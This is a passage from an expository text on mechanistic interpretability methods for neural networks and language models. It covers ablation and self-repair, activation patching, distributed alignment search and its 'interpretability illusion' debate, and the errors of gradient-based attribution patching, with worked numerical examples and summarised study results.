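Deleting a part completely may still leave the output unchanged if other parts compensate, as in the four-unit OR network. This compensation is fairly easy to measure in transformers. Because the residual stream is a sum of the parts' outputs, researchers can calculate a part's direct effect, which is how much it adds to a token's score without help from later parts. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes later in the network have restored 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

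In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, when they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

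In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of model, using ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the lost head. Some of it came from the normalisation step before the output weights rather than from any head or MLP. This step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger, including other parts' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they stress that the figure is imprecise.

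They traced another share of the self-repair to neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair even though no other component has taken over the head's work. The small drop accurately measures the combined contribution of the head and the neuron's response to it. With a true backup head, the drop would understate what the ablated head normally contributes.

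Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is this kind of released opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They set these neurons to a range of values, which they call doses. A dose of 1 is a neuron's own value, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the verdict, E, roughly followed a straight line:

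E = c + γλ

where λ is the dose and c and γ are fixed for that component. (The constant c can differ between true and false statements.) If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after the signal failed would produce a flat line and then a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

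Independent evidence suggests that opposition between layers is part of a model's normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network.

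The claim that this explains all self-repair is harder to support. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components linked to words about truth and falsity. In the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences in the small version of GPT-2, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from a Pythia model one at a time and found that suppression almost disappeared, while the net response from backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backups did not reproduce that response, so the backups were not simply reacting to a missing direct input.

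### Removing several parts together

If parts can stand in for one another, the natural remedy is to remove them together. In the "Mary and John" circuit, three heads called name movers copy the right name into the prediction, and eight others are known as their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one. Removing the three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all eleven heads' individual effects.

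It is hard to know which heads to ablate together, since the model's 144 heads make 487,344 possible groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid searching all of these groups by starting from main heads that the researcher already knows. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. With 141 candidates, this takes 284 evaluations of the model, including two shared reference runs.

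Their ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also prove that testing units one at a time can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. The two can have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated, and differ only after the main part is removed.

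The method depends on choosing the right main heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The list of backup heads used for scoring is also less reliable than a planted circuit, because earlier researchers identified the backups largely by removing the name movers and seeing which heads became active. A high score therefore mostly shows that two related kinds of ablation agree.

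### What goes in the missing part's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a part's output can harm a network. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing adds misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

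To separate the damage caused by losing a part's information from the damage caused by spoofing, Li and Janson used optimal ablation, which replaces the part's output with the constant that does the least damage. A constant contains no information about the current input, so any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by these standard methods therefore came from spoofing. Even the best constant may be a value that the part never outputs.

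Zero ablation causes particular trouble in transformers because of the normalisation step. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, while mean ablation shrank it on 99% of them and resample ablation on 91%. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

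Setting a neuron's output to zero can strengthen its signal, as measured by the doses that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, 4 is a dose of 1 and 2 is a dose of −1, so zero is a dose of −3, well past the value for "false". On the false statement, the signs are reversed and zero is a dose of 3, so zeroing the neuron triples the signal instead of removing it.

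Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every pair of statements. Resample ablation uses a natural value, but that value may conflict with the rest of the network's activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural activations that fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

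*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in image-recognition networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This may be because many units in such networks output zero whenever their feature is absent.

Mean and resample ablation also remove less information than zero ablation does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that they delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt has the "Mary and John" form, a head that recognises this form may have nearly the same output on all of them. Replacing that output with its mean changes almost nothing, so the head looks unnecessary. These methods are therefore useful for studying how the model picks the name, but misleading for someone who wants to find every part the task requires.

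Checking that an edited activation looks natural doesn't solve the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the network outside its usual range. Switching them off showed exactly which interventions had depended on them. For interventions that produced the intended answer on a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen measured the distance from each edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour. In all four models, this distance was worse than chance at identifying the answers that had come through a planted pathway.

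## Swapping activations to find where a variable is carried

Ablation can show that a part of a network matters, but reveals little about what information the part carries. Activation patching can reveal more because the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in only one respect. If copying an activation from the run on the first input into the run on the second makes the network give the first input's answer, the activation probably carries information about that difference.

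### The three runs

For the "Mary and John" task, a researcher might use a prompt that ends with "John gave a book to" (answer "Mary") for the clean run and one that ends with "Mary gave a book to" (answer "John") for the corrupted run. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run.

A common way to measure the effect uses the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

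recovery = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

If the margin is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the patch has recovered half of the difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from the clean run into the corrupted run "denoising", and the reverse "noising". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient for the clean answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary. When units are patched one at a time, only denoising detects the working units in the four-unit OR network, and only noising detects them in the AND version.

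Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted could change which parts of the model appear important.

Aswal and colleagues used denoising on the models that reason in hidden vectors. They ran each model on one problem, patched in activations from another, and measured how much this recovered the other problem's output. On the graph problems, patching the hidden thoughts recovered nothing. On arithmetic, patching any one of Coconut's thoughts recovered little, but patching all of them at once recovered more than patching the prompt did. Testing only one position at a time would therefore have badly understated the thoughts' influence.

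### Giving an algorithm the same swaps

Causal abstraction uses patching to test whether a network implements a specific algorithm. The researcher runs both on a base input, but gives one of the algorithm's variables, and the part of the network assigned to carry it, the values they take on a source input. The researcher then checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention training uses the same swaps, but it also changes the network's weights.

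One algorithm for the "Mary and John" task first works out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then answers with the name in the other position. Suppose the base prompt begins "Mary and John went to the store", the source prompt begins "John and Mary went to the store", and John gives the book in both. The algorithm's variable is then "second" for the base and "first" for the source. If the algorithm runs on the base with the variable set to "first", it answers with the second name, "John". Because "John" is the wrong answer to both prompts, a switch to "John" after the patch is fairly specific evidence that the network uses this algorithm.

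Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The small AND network from Geiger and colleagues scored 81.25% before its training step. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a perfect score for every variable means that every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

### Learning which direction to swap

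Patching a whole activation may replace several variables at once, and patching single neurons fails if a variable lies along a direction that mixes many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to swap. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

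h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

This gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Training starts with an arbitrary v and a set of base and source inputs. The algorithm determines the correct output for each swap, and gradient descent adjusts v, but not the network, to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct ones. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new inputs.

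For variables that need more than one direction, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation space. Grant and colleagues describe the rotation as dividing an activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus any remainder that isn't part of the algorithm. The researcher normally chooses how many directions each variable gets, though *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that learns the number. The restriction to rotations matters because, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows, a flexible enough non-linear alignment can match a network to any algorithm.

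In its first experiments, alignment search found perfect matches for two yes/no variables. One recorded whether two things were equal, and the other whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "animal". The directions for equality could not be split, but those for entailment could be split into directions for the identities of the two words. The network may therefore have represented only the words, and not separately whether one entailed the other, since swapping the words would change the entailment too.

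Alignment search is trained, so it can also fit peculiarities of its training data. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested it on grammatical constructions in Pythia 1B and found that it failed to generalise to a different kind of test sentence. Ordinary patching, which involves no training, gave similar scores on both kinds of sentence.

### A direction that opens an unused path

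A learned direction can pass a test on new data and still work through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't feed into anything. The second is always zero, but would strongly affect the output if it changed. The third carries the signal from the input to the output. The table shows the results for a base input of −1 and a source input of 1.

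| What is swapped | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the source has the value 1/√2 and the base has −1/√2. The swap therefore adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂, which takes them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes 1, as it would if the input had changed, although h₃ still holds the old value. Because h₁ differs between the source and the base, the swap switches on h₂, which no input does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

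They expected to find such directions in the MLPs of real transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, but a matrix reduces their outputs to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Like h₁, at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on anything later. Like h₂, others can affect the output but hardly vary with the variable.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the "Mary and John" task, looking for the variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and that heads in later layers read it, with no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. They used alignment search to learn one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it, and tested both on new names and sentence templates.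 They then removed the part of each direction that later components could not read. (For the residual stream, this meant the part that the three main name-mover heads could not read.)

| What is swapped | Fall in the margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
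| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that the model finds the two names equally likely, and a negative figure means that the swap made it more confident in its original answer. Swapping along the MLP direction had a substantial effect only when the direction's unreadable part was included, and swapping all the neurons had no such effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

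Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, and this direction had an even stronger effect. A successful swap in that MLP therefore can't be evidence of anything the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping a learned MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the readable part of that direction. They also showed that such a swap corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights, which could explain why earlier researchers were able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

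### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information.

They first argue that the readable-part test also rejects the true route, h₃. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that swapping with the readable part alone produces a fifth of the full effect, moving the output from −1 to −0.6.

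That calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length, about 0.45. The test that Makelov and colleagues describe rescales it to length 1 before swapping along it. The hidden units then become (−1, 0.8, −0.6), the output is 1, and h₃ passes. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling makes the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because this network has only one readable direction, so the test doesn't distinguish it from h₃ in the example meant to explain the test.

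The reply is still right on the more general point that activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so an unreadable part isn't suspicious by itself. Wu and colleagues also note that the small network could be described as computing x − x + x, where two copies of the input cancel and one remains. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden axes would give the illusory direction the role of h₃. They argue that doing the same in a transformer would mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which seem to have different functions. They also think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads contains signals that cancel almost exactly.

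The two groups agree about the measurements on GPT-2 but interpret them differently. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the learned direction was about 70% accurate in the residual stream and 4% accurate in the MLP. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that a large fall in the margin can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, if the swap lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several parts often contribute to one signal, so three parts with effects of this size could together switch the answer.

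Wu and colleagues are right that anyone relying on interchange intervention accuracy would have dismissed the MLP direction. They are also right to criticize the experiment on facts, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. Still, neither criticism makes the MLP direction a good explanation of how GPT-2 predicts a name. The swap shows that the direction can influence the answer, but the failure of the full MLP swap and the success with random weights are good reasons to doubt that the network normally uses it.

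### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests comparing any learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. That swap transfers everything the network computed there and requires no training.

Suppose Δ is the difference between the source and base activations, and w is the slope of the output with respect to each entry of the activation. For small changes,

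effect of swapping everything ≈ w · Δ

effect of swapping direction d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of swapping along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping everything, so one direction can have a larger effect than swapping everything only if the others have a combined effect of the opposite sign. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping everything has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If w = (0, 1) instead, swapping everything has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the same illusion as before, since the input changes only the first entry and the output depends only on the second.

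Alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so training favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Across fourteen models, the typical learned direction had 1.6 to 3 times that effect. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect of changing the input, the typical direction's effect was within 3% of the target.

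A second difference between the inputs doesn't seem to explain the excess. In some tasks, the source sentence had a different noun as well as a different grammatical number, as in "senators" and "minister", and the change of noun could have pushed the output the other way when the researchers swapped everything. But the excess was about the same when they changed only the number.

Swapping only the direction learned by alignment search also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six small models. For example, at the word "cherished" in a film review, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole activation had 9% of the effect of changing the input, while swapping the learned direction had 86%. Most of the difference came from later attention heads attending more to the word. With attention held fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%.

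Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping along a learned direction together with the effect of swapping everything in the same place. If the full swap has no effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. This check would have caught the MLP direction in GPT-2, but not (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network, whose effect exactly equals that of the full swap. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the full swap, with a fall of 140.7% compared with 123.6%. The comparison shows how much of an effect training the direction may have added, but it can't identify the right direction.

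### Searches with a planted shortcut

The InterpBench models give patching a rather easy test, because Gupta and colleagues trained them to respond to patches as the planted circuit requires.

In a harder test, Liu and Chen trained alignment search on the language models in which they had planted extra pathways, then again switched the pathways off to see which successful swaps had depended on them. The ground truth is therefore the measured contribution of the planted pathway, and the model's own mechanism remains unknown. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin, with ranges covering three kinds of pathway.

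| Model | Choosing "he" or "she" | Choosing a singular or plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the pronoun task, the search therefore relied mainly on the model's own mechanism in at most a fifth of its successes. It did better on verbs, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong, but the improvement was smaller in the larger models. Liu and Chen had made the pathways powerful, so these figures measure what the search does when a good shortcut exists, not how often ordinary models have one. With a fourth kind of pathway, which kept every neuron within its usual range, the share on the pronoun task was only 6–25%.

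Penalising unusual activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model where they tried it. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the first three kinds of pathway from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't solve the problem when they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes came through the planted pathways.

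Liu and Chen also looked for such shortcuts in the unmodified models by forcing later neurons back into their usual ranges and checking whether the decision stayed the same. For ordinary patching and unrestricted alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when they barred the search from the main directions. In one such test on verbs, 49 of 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity, though later layers compensating for the intervention could have inflated that number. The check would also miss many shortcuts. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80–94% of the swaps that succeeded only because of the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on the fourth.

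## Gradient attribution: estimating an effect without measuring it

Activation patching takes one run per part, which can be far too many in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradient attribution instead uses slopes to estimate the effects of parts inside a network. Researchers also use it to score inputs, such as the pixels of an image.

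### The estimate and its error

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of an activation patch. Suppose M(a) is some measure of the output, such as the margin between two names, as a function of one part's activation a. A patch changes a to a + δ, and its true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion rewrites this effect using the derivatives of M at a:

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

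Here ∇M is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, ∇M · δ, which is the slope estimate from the first section.

For small patches, the error is mostly the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ. For larger ones, even the sign of the estimate can be wrong. Suppose M(a) = a² and a patch moves a from −1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at −1 is −2 and δ is 4, which gives an estimate of −8. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × 4² = 16, and adding it gives the correct effect, 8. (The match is exact because a² has no higher-order terms.)

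Saturation makes estimates too small, as it did in the four-unit OR network. In transformers, saturation often affects attention. If a head chooses between two positions, its weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 10, the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. A patch that changes s to −10 moves nearly all the attention to the other position, so the weight changes by about −1, but the estimated change is −20 × 0.000045, or −0.0009.

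Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head calculates its scores. They address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Estimates can also fail when a part's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part directly raises the output by 1, and a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.9, so the true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated total effect falls to 0.01. If it overestimates by 20%, the estimate becomes −0.08, which has the wrong sign. Self-repair produces this kind of opposition between layers.

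To reduce these misses, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. When the blocked layer is the one whose response cancels the direct effect, the direct effect remains in the estimate. They average the absolute values of the estimates, so the result gives the size of an effect but not its sign.

### Scoring the connections between parts

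Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to the edges of a network's graph. Their method, edge attribution patching, gives the edge from part u to part v the score

score(u → v) = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and zᵤ′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the output measure L with respect to v's input. The procedure has five steps:

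1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and save every part's output.
2. Do the same on the clean prompt.
3. Run a backward pass from L to get the gradient at every part's input.
4. Calculate the score of every edge.
5. Average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

The small version of GPT-2 has 32,491 edges, and three passes per pair of prompts are enough to score them all.

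Syed and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching effects in a small transformer that completes Python documentation, and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit suggested that the scores were typically about twice the true effects. For the most overestimated edges, as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

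The method fails with one common output measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. This divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has been patched, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where every slope is zero and every edge therefore scores zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with flat slopes by borrowing from integrated gradients. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

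score(u → v) = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

The sum runs from k = 1 to m, and x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use five blends. Most blends are not real text, but their gradients are usually not zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence works too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that both versions need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, which limits the tasks they can be used for.

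The blending also changes what the score estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that all the parts move together along the path, so the score for one edge includes its interactions with others. In the OR network at a = 1, moving h₁ and h₂ together gives each a score of ½, whereas moving h₁ alone while h₂ stays at 1 gives h₁ a score of 0, the exact effect of zeroing it.

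Moving one part at a time gives the exact patching effect if the steps are small enough, but it's slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so taking ten steps for each requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. A single task takes about 25 days on one graphics card.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their ground truth was the exact patching effect, which they measured by carrying out the patches.

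The error in a gradient estimate depends mainly on how later layers respond to the patch, which the curvature of the patched part itself doesn't reveal. For a neuron, this local curvature is the second derivative of the nonlinear function it applies. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of the whole network's output with respect to the same neuron. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

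Their correction adds the second-order term for the whole network. The full Hessian would be far too large to calculate, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. The same term provides a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

The score is the size of the missing second-order term relative to the estimate. In the a² example it is 16/8 = 2, a clear warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for rejecting them.

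The second-order correction can overshoot when a patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into several small steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
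|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "Mary and John" | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "Mary and John" | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| GPT-2 small, choosing a later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Pythia-410M, "Mary and John" | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The correction worked better for typical heads than for these influential ones. Across all the heads tested in four models, one step cut the median error by 72–90%, for example from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M.

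Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients for one head should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but on the "Mary and John" task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35.

Even so, a better estimate can change which parts a researcher notices. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect on the "Mary and John" task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th of 144. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

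Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many parts' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. They measured a sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B and shifted the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. A part's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Correcting for each head's typical error, learned from earlier prompts, reduced the error in its average effect on factual prompts by 75–79%.

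These studies test how well attribution patching predicts the results of patching, not whether it recovers a known mechanism. In the OR network at a = 1, it would perfectly predict the effect of zeroing each unit, yet rank both working units level with the idle ones. A more accurate estimate is a better substitute for single-part patching, but it fails on redundant parts in the same way. The next section covers how well the estimates find planted circuits.

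### Scoring the inputs

Attribution methods for inputs usually assign a score to each part of the input, such as each pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that would distinguish a bad method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. One axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Another requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

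With a few further axioms, integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies them all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The choice matters even for the function min(x₁, x₂). If the inputs (x₁, x₂) go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

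Other researchers have since tested attribution methods on data where they know which inputs are informative. These tests have their own difficulty, because a model may have a good reason to use an input that is unrelated to the label.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a medical test whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose the disease is equally common in women and men and always raises the reading by 2:

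| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 12 |
| Men | 12 | 14 |

Sex alone doesn't predict who is ill, and a reading of 12 is ambiguous. Together they give a perfect diagnosis, because once 2 is subtracted from each man's reading, only the people who are ill score above 11. A linear model that does this gives the reading a weight of 1 and sex a weight of −2. Sex is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label but helps a model remove unwanted variation from another input. Haufe's heartbeat example had the same structure.

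Whether an attribution method should give sex any weight depends on what the user wants to learn. A doctor who concludes from the weight that men are less likely to have the disease is wrong. But changing a patient's recorded sex from female to male, with the reading fixed at 12, changes the model's output from ill to healthy, so a score of zero for sex would be wrong for someone who wants to know how the model works.

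Wilming and colleagues define an important input as one that is statistically related to the label, so they count any weight on a suppressor as a mistake. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. They also added correlated noise to every pixel. Linear classifiers trained on these images were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

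The researchers then scored each attribution method by how well it ranked signal pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one input, levelled off at about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values between images and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored moderately, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the layers. Haufe's activation patterns and several related methods came close to 1.

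The definition of the right answer almost guarantees that activation patterns succeed, because they measure each pixel's covariance with the classifier's output, and the "important" pixels are those that vary with the class. In the medical example, an activation pattern would give sex a score of zero, which correctly shows that sex is unrelated to the disease but misses that the model uses it. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that LRP also reduces to these weights. Both methods therefore give suppressors a nonzero score, because the model uses them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves a similar result for several other methods with two correlated inputs.

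### Planted shapes and brain scans

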